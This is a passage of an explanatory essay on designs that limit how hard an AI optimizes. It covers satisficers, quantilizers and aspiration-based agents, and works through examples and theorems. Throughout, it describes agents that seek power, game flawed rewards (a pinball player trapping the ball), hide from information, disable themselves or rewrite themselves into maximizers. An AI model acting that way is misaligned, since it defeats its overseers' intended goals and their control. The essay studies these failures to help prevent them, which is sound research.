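An agent with a narrow interval around 0.52 could follow this last policy. It would choose 0.9 over 0.7, but toss a coin between 0.9 and 0.4 and between 0.7 and 0.4. A maximizer tosses coins only between options it values equally, so to follow this policy it would have to value 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 equally. But then it would have no reason to always choose 0.9 over 0.7.

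In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong gives an example in which following a ranking would make the agent miss its target. Three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One of them will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. It wants its expected utility, calculated before the removal, to be between 4 and 6.

There are three possible pairs, so the agent has eight policies that don't involve chance. Six of them follow a ranking, and their averages all fall outside the range. For example, if the agent ranks 5 first, then 10, then 0, it gets 5, 5 or 10, which averages 6.7. The other two policies are circular. The agent takes 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0 over 10, or makes the opposite choice in each pair, and both policies average exactly 5. Tossing a coin every time also averages 5. So this agent can succeed only if it doesn't optimize by description,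 at least in the sense of following one ranking.

Armstrong presented such agents as exceptions to the thesis that almost any agent able to modify itself will become an expected utility maximizer. A common argument for the thesis is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up worse off and get nothing in return. But an agent can avoid this without a complete ranking of its options. The job-seeker described earlier sets minimums for salary and climate but has no exchange rate between them. Suppose she has no preference between a sunny job at $50,000 and a rainy one at $70,000, or between the rainy one and a sunny job at $49,000. She might swap the first for the second and the second for the third, and end up $1,000 worse off in the same climate. No utility function fits her preferences, because both sunny jobs would have to be worth as much as the rainy one. She can still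 protect herself without becoming a maximizer if she remembers the jobs she has given up and never accepts a job worse than one of those.

But an upper limit on expected utility doesn't make an agent safe. To get an expected utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent could follow an extreme policy that reaches 1, but deliberately fail 10% of the time. Armstrong accepted that such an agent was no real improvement on a satisficer, which may also choose the extreme policy but doesn't have to.

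The limits also give the agent a reason to avoid information. If its expected utility is inside the interval, new information could move it outside, so the agent may prefer not to learn it. In 2011 Armstrong found a similar flaw in a satisficer that must never let its expected utility drop below the threshold again. Once it reached the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off. The 2017 agents may also rewrite themselves, though not necessarily as maximizers of $U$. Suppose the three actions yield 0, 4 and 11 instead. If chance removes the action that yields 11, the agent can't get more than 4. It would therefore want to commit beforehand to the circular policy or the coin toss, since both still average 5.

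### Four outcomes behind two doors

A satisficer that never rewrites itself may still gather resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines how often agents choose actions that keep many outcomes within reach, such as staying alive in a video game. Alex Turner had argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power. The 2022 paper's satisficer considers every outcome it could bring about and picks at random from those that meet its threshold.

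Suppose the left door leads to one outcome and the right door leads to three, from which the agent can choose once it is through. The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. For each door, the table counts the assignments under which the agent is more likely to go through that door than the other.

| Threshold | Right door more likely | Equally likely | Left door more likely | Average chance of the right door |
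|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |

With a threshold of 4, the agent accepts only the best outcome, so it is a maximizer. With a threshold of 1, it accepts every outcome and ignores the utilities. In both cases it goes through the right door 75% of the time on average, because three of the four outcomes are there. Lowering the threshold doesn't reduce this tendency. An agent that looked for the worst outcome would also go right 75% of the time on average.

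Turner and Tadepalli trace the lean to a property they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if we can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another by changing a parameter, here the utility function. Suppose a maximizer favours the left door under some assignment. If we swap the left outcome's utility with that of any of the three on the right, it will go right instead. So each assignment that favours the left door corresponds to three that favour the right one, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6 in the first row. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same kind of bound holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

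The bound doesn't count ties, and a satisficer can have many. In one of their examples, there are three outcomes, two of them on the side with more options, and two outcomes reach the threshold. The satisficer is more likely to choose that side under only two of the six possible assignments of utilities to outcomes. Under the other four, it is equally likely to choose either side.

The theorem doesn't cover the kettle shopper's rule, because her choice also depends on the order of her list. If the agent always considers the left outcome first and takes it if it passes, it goes left under 6 assignments when the threshold is 4, 12 when it is 3, and 18 when it is 2. For this satisficer, lowering the threshold does reduce the lean, and a threshold of 2 or lower reverses it.

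The options being counted must also be separate outcomes. Suppose the left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to two machines. One machine yields outcome B with 70% probability and outcome C otherwise, and the other yields C with 70% probability and B otherwise. The agent has one option on the left and two on the right. But if the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order and the threshold is 8, the agent goes left in the four of six possible assignments where A has a utility of 10 or 9, because a machine's expected utility reaches the threshold only when both B and C do.

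The theorem counts utility functions and gives every reassignment the same weight, but designers don't choose a machine's goal at random. If they know that the best outcome is behind the left door and build a maximizer, it will go left. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power against human interests. The results matter more when designers can't foresee what a goal will lead to, because then they can't count on having chosen one of the exceptions.

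The agent in the table can choose its outcome at random, but it still has to bring that outcome about. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference between random actions and random outcomes to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. In Pac-Man, a player who presses buttons at random will probably run into a ghost soon. A player who picks a final state at random and can reliably reach it will usually have to stay alive, because most final states come after the player first meets a ghost. Choosing a destination requires no optimization in any sense, but reliably reaching it despite obstacles is optimization by effect.

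They discuss the same point for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game about avoiding traps and collecting treasure. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks a reachable screen at random and then goes there will nearly always leave the room. DQN, a learning method from 2015, explored too poorly to train a player that left the room, whatever treasure the designers rewarded. A later method, Go-Explore, explores much better, so changing the reward can probably send its players to many more places. They expect better training methods to be easier to retarget in general, which would strengthen the tendency to keep options open as machines become more capable.

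## A random draw from the better options

Armstrong's satisficer is undefined because nothing determines which acceptable plan it picks. Jessica Taylor filled this gap with a design she called a quantilizer, which chooses a plan by random draw. She described it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing.

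A quantilizer has a utility function, a fraction $q$ and a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps actions from the top down until their base probabilities add up to $q$. Then it draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it copies the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

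Suppose a factory wants to cut its costs, and we know how often managers choose each of four plans.

| Plan | Yearly saving | Chance that a manager picks it | Chance with $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the exhaust filter | $90,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Insulate the pipes | $50,000 | 8.9% | 89% |
| Renegotiate the electricity contract | $20,000 | 41% | 10% |
| Change nothing | $0 | 50% | 0% |

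The top two plans have a combined base probability of 9%, so the top 10% also includes one percentage point of the contract plan's probability. A maximizer would switch off the filter every time, while the quantilizer does so 1% of the time. The quantilizer saves $47,400 on average, compared with $12,740 for the managers.

### The guarantee

Let $p(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If $a$ lies entirely within the top fraction, $Q(a) = p(a)/q$. If it lies partly or entirely outside, $Q(a)$ is smaller. So for every action,

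$$Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that $a$ does, whether or not the utility function accounts for it. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose switching off the filter does $1 million of damage and managers cause $1,000 of damage on average. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer causes $10,000 on average, which is the limit. The selection strength is $\log_2(1/q)$, or 3.3 bits in this case, and each extra bit doubles the limit on harm.

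Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected utility without making some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A commenter in the thread *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. It holds because the best way to use the limit is to raise the probability of the highest-ranked actions as far as it allows. For example, best-of-10 also makes no action more than ten times as likely. But with many possible actions, it picks on average at about the 91st percentile of the base distribution, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks on average at the 95th.

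The same commenter points out that developers who train language models on human feedback also keep them close to a base model, by penalizing KL divergence from it. This protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average. Raising a harmful action from 0.01% to 10%, and scaling down everything else proportionally, adds only 0.9 bits of divergence, although the action becomes 1,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may diverge by 3.3 bits, but it makes no action more than ten times as likely. The distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence has no cut-off and raises probabilities smoothly with the score. Khalaf and colleagues approximate it by generating a random number of answers and keeping the best, a method they call Best-of-Poisson.

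### Drawing until a threshold

Suppose a fraction $q$ of candidates reaches some threshold, and a program draws from the base distribution until one passes. It returns a given passing action $a$ on the first draw with probability $p(a)$, on the second with probability $(1-q)\,p(a)$, and so on. The total is

$$p(a)\left[1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(a)}{q},$$

the same as for a quantilizer. In the factory, drawing plans until one saves at least $50,000 is the same as quantilizing with $q = 0.09$.

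The two designs behave differently as the task gets harder. If the threshold is fixed, $q$ shrinks and the limit on harm gets weaker. Fixing $q$ instead keeps the limit the same, but the result may not be good enough, because the top tenth of the managers' ideas won't help much if none of the managers has a good idea.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the threshold form for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches the threshold, and stays there. The threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupt states. Suppose there are 10,000 states, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them is corrupt. The threshold is then 0.99 and about 100 states reach it, so the agent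 has at most about a 1% chance of ending up in the corrupt one. Its average true reward is at least about 0.98. But the agent has to visit the corrupt state while exploring, so the method is suitable only if a visit does no lasting damage.

A quantilizer doesn't need an optimizer by mechanism, because it can work by drawing actions at random until one reaches a threshold. A program could draw 1,000 actions, note the lowest score among the best 100, and then draw new ones until one reaches that score. This final round of drawing takes about $1/q$ draws per decision, which is easy for $q = 0.1$ but impractical for $q = 10^{-9}$ if each evaluation is slow. Designers who want selection that strong will probably use a search that steers towards high scores, which is an optimizer by mechanism.

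Repetition has the same effect. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* studies a search method that samples solutions, shifts its distribution towards the highest-scoring percentage, and repeats. One round resembles quantilization, but over many rounds the method is an optimizer by mechanism, because each round's scores determine where it searches next.

Whether a quantilizer optimizes by description depends on whether we treat it as choosing probability distributions or actions. By Taylor's theorem, it picks the best distribution among those that respect the limit. But its choices of actions don't fit a single ranking. Suppose four equally likely actions score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and $q = 0.5$. The quantilizer takes the third and fourth actions equally often. If the first two become unavailable, it always takes the fourth, because that action alone is now the top half. A satisficer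 with a threshold of 3 would accept either action in both cases. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lists quantilizers among the agent designs whose goal isn't maximization.

### Whose behaviour to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The draw is probably safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple, but we have to trust the heap, which stands for the distribution the quantilizer draws from. The essay raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

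Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the base distribution, and a program would have to learn it from examples. If its model of people is very good, there may be little left to choose from. Suppose the model is 95% sure what a manager will do. All other actions together then fill at most half of the top 10%, so the quantilizer does the expected thing at least half the time. If the model is poor, it may give too much probability to things that people practically never do. Suppose a manager would sabotage the factory one time in a billion, but the model puts the chance at one in 1,000. With $q = 0.1$, the guarantee limits the chance of sabotage to ten times the model's estimate rather than ten times the true rate, so the quantilizer could sabotage the factory 1% of the time.

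Someone also has to choose $q$. *Embedded Agency* describes the risk setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as we turn it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If the factory lowers $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the average saving rises from $47,400 to $54,000, so anyone who saw only the savings would think the change had worked. But the chance of switching off the filter rises from 1% to 10%, and after subtracting the expected damage, a gain of $37,400 becomes a loss of $46,000.

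The guarantee is also weak if harmful actions are common in the base distribution. If 5% of people's actions are harmful, up to half of the actions of a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may be harmful, and if 10% are, all of them may be. As MIRI notes, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose nine in ten ordinary actions do $10 of good and one in ten does $90 of harm, none of it included in the score. These effects cancel on average, but if the harmful tenth has the highest scores, the quantilizer takes only harmful actions and does $90 of harm each time.

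Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general result. If the unscored effect of an action is never better than $c$, and averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, then under a quantilizer it averages at least

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $c = 10$, $k = 0$ and $q = 0.1$, this gives the loss of $90. If unscored effects are never good, $c$ is zero and only Taylor's limit remains. If they can be arbitrarily good, the quantilizer has no useful guarantee. In that case, copying people gives a better guarantee, and so does maximizing the score if there is a limit to how bad the unscored effects can be.

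### Cutting off the very top

If the most dangerous actions have the highest scores, it seems odd to keep them in the draw. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer shouldn't draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

Taylor's guarantee holds whichever actions are harmful. Without an assumption about which ones are, removing the top 1% of actions from the top 10% doesn't help. Each remaining action becomes 11.1 times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing, rather than ten times, and the average score falls. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is riskier still, because if that action is harmful, the harm is certain, however rarely people would have taken it.

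The cut helps if we know that the danger is at the top. The factory would lose little by dropping the filter plan, and this would remove all the damage. According to one reply to Altair, the cut makes sense when most disasters come from actions that score at the 99.99th percentile but are actually bad. Another reply considers a score that equals the true value plus an error that is occasionally enormous. If we know the distributions of the true value and the error, we can calculate the best percentile and should take the action there every time. But small mistakes about the distributions can change that percentile a lot, and a random draw doesn't require us to know them.

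### Many choices in a row

Suppose a six-digit code opens a dangerous valve, and someone pressing digits at random has a one-in-a-million chance of entering it. A program that quantilizes over whole codes with $q = 0.1$ has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of opening the valve. If the program instead quantilizes over each digit separately, and the correct digit always scores highest, then the top tenth of the ten digits is the correct one, and the program opens the valve every time. Each correct digit becomes ten times as likely, and over six digits these factors multiply to a million.

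Limiting each choice separately is enough if the harms from the choices add up. If a program makes six separate purchases, each with at most ten times the usual expected harm, the total expected harm is also at most ten times the usual total. The valve case is different because the harm comes from the combination of choices.

One of the answers to Altair makes a similar point, that a hundred actions at the 99th percentile don't make a plan at the 99th percentile. Such a series soon leaves the range of human behaviour. If each of the hundred choices has $q = 0.01$, the whole series can become up to $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$, times more likely, and a limit that high gives no protection.

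Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this build-up, but it may not be enough for an ambitious task. According to the same answer, an AI that cures cancer has to do something unlikely, so we can't restrict it to what is likely. If one human plan in a billion would work, $q$ has to be around one in a billion for the quantilizer to be likely to pick a plan that works. The expected harm could then be a billion times that of an ordinary plan.

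### Whether it would build a maximizer

For Armstrong's satisficer, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest acceptable plan. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people would build a maximizer in one in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do so in at most one in 10,000, however high the expected utility of building one.

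That is an advantage over a satisficer whose order of search is unknown, but it depends on how unusual the step is. Over 10,000 decisions, the limits add up to 1, so they rule nothing out. Building a maximizer also isn't unusual for a programmer writing a planning tool, since many ordinary planning tools look for the best plan. A quantilizer that imitates programmers may therefore build maximizers fairly often. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

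Whether a quantilizer gathers resources depends on the base distribution in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the retargetable decision-makers that tend to keep options open. In the example with one outcome behind the left door and three behind the right, suppose the base distribution makes all four outcomes equally likely. With $q = 0.5$, the quantilizer goes right 75% of the time on average, as the satisficer did. But if people go left 90% of the time and the base distribution reflects this, the quantilizer goes right at most 20% of the time, whatever the utilities are.

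### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where maximizing a proxy goes wrong:

- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a car to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
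- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball.

Carey had 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of people playing the three games. He trained neural networks to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores, with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.01, and compared them with a network that imitated all the recordings. These quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. They beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where only the version with $q = 0.01$ beat it by much, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

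The theory predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, but that prediction failed. A shortage of data may be one reason, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, so they could only approximate the right draw. They also needed an optimizer during training, because training a neural network to imitate means repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors.

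LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. But some recent methods for language models use parts of the design.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats a model's possible answers to a question like successive offers on a house, where waiting for another one uses computing time. A fixed threshold works badly because reward models' scores span very different ranges for different questions. The method therefore sets its benchmark at a chosen percentile of the scores for each question, as a quantilizer does. Answers above the benchmark count as equally good, and answers below it count in proportion to their quality. This removes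 the incentive to search for extreme scores, although the program still calculates when to stop.

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies a threshold to each step of a model's reasoning. The model writes one step, and the same network, with a small added component, scores it. If the score reaches the threshold, the model keeps the step. Otherwise it discards the step and writes another from the same starting point, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, it keeps the highest-scoring one, so the method falls back on best-of-N. The researchers set the threshold in advance to produce a chosen rejection rate.

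Suppose that rate is 20% at every step. Each accepted step is then at most 1.25 times as likely as before, but over 50 steps the limit grows to about 70,000 times. The method also allows only a fixed number of rejections per answer, after which the model keeps whatever it writes. This saves computing time and limits how far the selection can compound.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-N but subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, on the assumption that the reward model is reliable only for typical ones. The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and a set of varied reasoning tasks, BigBench-Hard. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can be safer than drawing at random from the best of them if the penalty catches the answers that the reward model overrates. If the penalty misses one, the only remaining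 protection is that best-of-N can make that answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw.

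## A planner that aims at a target value instead of a maximum

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores, even though it makes the final choice at random. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked with colleagues since 2023 on agents that don't treat more as better. His project, SatisfIA, gives an agent ranges to stay within, called aspirations. For example, an AI that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world GDP, rather than maximize some function of temperature and GDP.

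In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of one quantity equal a target. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a post from October 2023, gives the example of a satisficer that picks at least a given number of apples, whereas the new agent picks that number on average. One reason the post gives for the change is Armstrong's argument that a satisficer can easily turn itself into a maximizer. Like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, the new agent usually can't meet its goal by becoming a maximizer.

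Suppose a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If it has $x$ apples left, it sends its robot out with a target of $21 + (5 - x)$, so that the stock after each trip averages 26. If someone steals ten apples, the next target is ten higher. Over many weeks, the household and its robot therefore optimize by effect, although neither looks for a maximum.

### Hitting the target on average

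A crude way for an agent to hit any target between the lowest and highest expected totals within its reach is to maximize with some probability and otherwise minimize. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from April 2024, warns that this would be catastrophic. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature matches the target.

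The post's own algorithm tries to reach the average through more moderate actions:

1. For every action, work out the lowest and the highest expected total that it still allows.
2. Give every action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
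4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
5. Take the chosen action and observe the result.
6. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the action's target had in the action's range. Then return to step 2.

In the post's example, the robot can walk to a market, take a bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but the bus does so with probability 2/3. At the market, the robot buys either three or six apples. Its target is 2.5.

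| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home in step 3, it walks with probability 5/6, since $\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot 3 = 2.5$. At the market its target is 3, so it buys three apples.

If the bus is one of the two actions, the robot takes it for certain, because the bus already has the right target. That target, 2.5, is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. The average target is $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 3.75 = 2.5$, as required.

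A simpler rule would subtract whatever the robot has gained so far from its target. But the bus ride yields no apples, so the target would stay at 2.5 whether or not the robot reached the market. The closest the robot could then get would be three apples at the market and none at home, which averages 2.

The post proves that the algorithm hits the target on average if the target is within reach at the start and the agent predicts the probabilities correctly. Step 4 makes the two actions average out to the current target. Step 6 rescales linearly, so the targets for the situations that might come next average out to the action's target. Working backwards from the end of the task extends this result to the whole task. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can return to.

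The guarantee covers only the average, and the two ways of reaching 2.5 spread the results differently.

| Apples | Walk or stay at home | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Step 2 keeps the spread low by changing the target only when necessary, but this can lead to extreme behaviour. If the agent takes an action whose range doesn't contain the current target, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. The robot that walks buys as few apples as it can. The agent could avoid such extremes by rescaling in step 2 as well, but the results would vary more. For example, if it can buy at most one apple a day for two days and its target is one apple, it always ends up with one under the algorithm above, but with rescaling, half the time it ends up with none or two.

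Mixing also gives some protection against a flawed score. In the earlier example, a harmful plan scores 1,000 and harmless ones score up to 100. If the target is 80 and the agent mixes a plan that scores 50 with one that scores 90, it chooses the higher-scoring plan 75% of the time. If it mixes the same 50-point plan with the harmful one, it chooses the harmful plan only 3% of the time, because a plan that scores so far above the target needs little weight to raise the average to 80. But if the harmful plan scored 81, the agent would choose it 97% of the time.

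### Whether finding the range takes a maximizer

Step 1 requires the highest expected total from each situation $s$. The agent calculates it with

$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_a Q_{\max}(s, a),$$

where $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ is the expected gain from action $a$ plus the average of $V_{\max}$ over the situations that might follow. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent finds the best action in every situation, and then does the same for the worst. So the basic algorithm does need a maximizer. To learn that walking allows up to six apples, the robot has to find the plan that yields six.

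The preparation therefore contains an optimizer by mechanism, but the choice between two actions doesn't favour higher totals. This matters for safety, because the agent usually has no reason to carry out the maximizing plan. But the plan exists, so anyone who can edit the program could easily make the agent follow it. The distinction also disappears when the target is at the top of the range. If the target is six apples, the robot has to walk and buy six, as a maximizer would.

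However, the ends of the range can come from any two plans, not just the best and worst, as long as one yields more than the target and the other less. The robot could use "take the bus and buy three apples", which yields two on average, and "walk and buy three apples", which yields three. With these, it can reach any average from two to three, and it never buys six. A person could write down both plans without searching for a maximum or a minimum.

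The hard part is finding a plan that yields more than an ambitious target. If random plans fall above and below the target equally often, an agent needs three draws on average to find one on each side. If only one plan in a million exceeds the target, it needs about a million draws. This random search is itself a satisficer, with a selection strength of about 20 bits. As with a very selective quantilizer, designers will probably prefer an optimizer by mechanism to random search.

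### Several quantities at once

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most one euro each. In their version, the agent must bring the expected totals of several quantities into a target set. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

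With two quantities, the attainable combinations form a polygon, and each corner is the result of a plan that maximizes some weighted sum of the quantities. Because there may be a great many corners, Dima and colleagues replace the polygon with a triangle inside it, whose corners are the results of three reference plans. With $d$ quantities, they use $d + 1$ plans and a shape called a simplex, which is a tetrahedron for $d = 3$.

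An agent can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing the three plans. Suppose staying at home yields no fruit and costs nothing, the market supplies 12 pieces for 12 euros, and a shop supplies 12 for 24 euros. To get nine pieces for 12 euros on average, the agent can stay at home 25% of the time, go to the market 50% of the time and the shop 25%. This again meets the targets only on average, since the household gets no fruit one day in four.

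The agent makes a new choice at every step to avoid simply mixing whole plans. It first picks any available action. Then, for each corner of the simplex, it picks a counterweight action that can move the expected totals towards that corner. For each of these actions, it shifts the target set until it fits inside the action's own simplex, shrinking the set if necessary. It then calculates probabilities for choosing among the actions that bring the average back into the original target set. Dima and colleagues prove that such probabilities always exist.

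Of the probabilities that work, the agent uses those that make the freely picked action most likely. It finds them by linear programming, so even the choice of action includes a maximization here. But this maximization doesn't push any quantity in the world upwards, because it applies only to the probability of one of the agent's own actions, which the agent can pick without regard to its totals.

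The calculation remains manageable as the world gets larger. If the target set is itself a simplex, then for a given numerical precision, each choice takes time at most proportional to $d^4$ times the number of actions, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of situations. Doubling $d$, the number of quantities, makes a choice up to 16 times as slow. For each plan the agent evaluates, the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between situations.

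Finding the reference plans takes optimization in the paper's version too. The agent picks a random direction and works backwards through the task, choosing at each step the action that brings the expected totals closest to that direction from the target. It then tries directions it hasn't covered until $d + 1$ of its plans surround the target. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many plans this takes. They simulated 1,000 random worlds for each number of quantities from one to eight, with ten time steps and two possible actions per step. On average, the agent needed fewer than $2d + 1$ plans, so fewer than 17 for eight quantities. Dima and colleagues only conjecture that other worlds behave similarly.

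The agent can also start out as a satisficer. With one quantity, the target set is a range. If the upper end of that range is the highest total the agent can reach, the agent only has to achieve at least the lower end, and maximizing is acceptable. But the range may shrink as the agent moves on, and if its upper end falls below the new maximum, maximizing would overshoot from then on.

### Choosing among the plans that meet the target

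A maximizer usually has one best plan or very few, while many plans can meet a target. The team wants to use this freedom for safety. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria for picking the actions that the agent mixes:

- how much the total varies around its average;
- how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks;
- how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned.

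They call the last of these the "disordering potential". It is the highest entropy that the agent could give to the sequence of future situations, and in a situation $s$ it equals

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the entropy still possible after action $a$. If actions have certain results that differ from one another, this is just the logarithm of the number of possible futures. In the example with one outcome behind the left door and three behind the right, the potential is $\log 1 = 0$ on the left and $\log 3$ on the right. An agent that prefers a low value leans towards the left door, whereas Turner and Tadepalli found that many agents lean to the right. Their theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its choice depends on more than expected utility.

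An agent that minimizes such a criterion is optimizing again, with the criterion as a new proxy, even though it meets the target either way. Heitzig's team ran into this problem with an agent that must collect 14 apples in a week and can pick or eat up to six a day. They tried two criteria meant to prevent extreme actions.

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples picked from day 1 to day 7 |
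|---|---|
| Distance of its target from the middle of the remaining range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of that day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

Both agents pick the maximum of six apples on two days, although picking two every day would also have worked. The team attributes this to the criteria looking only one step ahead. Criteria that look further ahead should do better here, but they could fail in unanticipated ways.

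An agent that also minimizes the variation of the total has a reason to keep making the result more certain, like the paperclip agent that never stops checking. A commenter under *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* worried that a powerful agent would try unreasonably hard to maximize its chance of getting exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent targets only the average, which is true of the basic goal but not when the agent also minimizes variation.

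Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting any criterion fully determine the action. They suggest drawing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{-\beta g(a)},$$

where $g(a)$ combines the criteria into a single measure of risk. Suppose three actions have risks of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the agent draws them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\beta = 5$, it draws the first 99% of the time, which is practically minimization. So the design doesn't eliminate the question of how strongly to optimize. It moves the question from the task to the safety criteria, where $\beta$ plays much the same role as the fraction $q$ in a quantilizer.

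A commenter under *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* similarly concluded that an agent choosing among whole plans should mix plans from a mostly safe distribution rather than take those that come closest to the target, because the closest ones might contain an optimizer aimed at that target. The person who replied agreed.

### Experiments with agents that learn

A planner needs a model of the world, but the first experiments used agents that learned by trial and error. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, adapted a standard method called Q-learning during an internship with Heitzig. A Q-learning program learns how much total reward to expect after each action, then takes the action with the highest expected total. Dumas tested several variants on repeated bandit games and two small grid worlds, one of them a boat race. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*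 reports the results.

At each step, the simplest variant aims for a fixed relative position $\lambda$ between the lowest and the highest value, with no target for the total. Setting $\lambda = 0$ means minimizing and $\lambda = 1$ means maximizing. But the designer can't tell from $\lambda$ how much the agent will get. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the apple robot would aim for 4.5 apples at the market but only 2.25 from home, although the halfway point between zero and six is 3. In the bandit games, the reward rose in proportion to $\lambda$, but in the boat race the relationship looked quadratic. Even with $\lambda$ below 1, an agent may also come close enough to maximizing to exploit a flawed reward.

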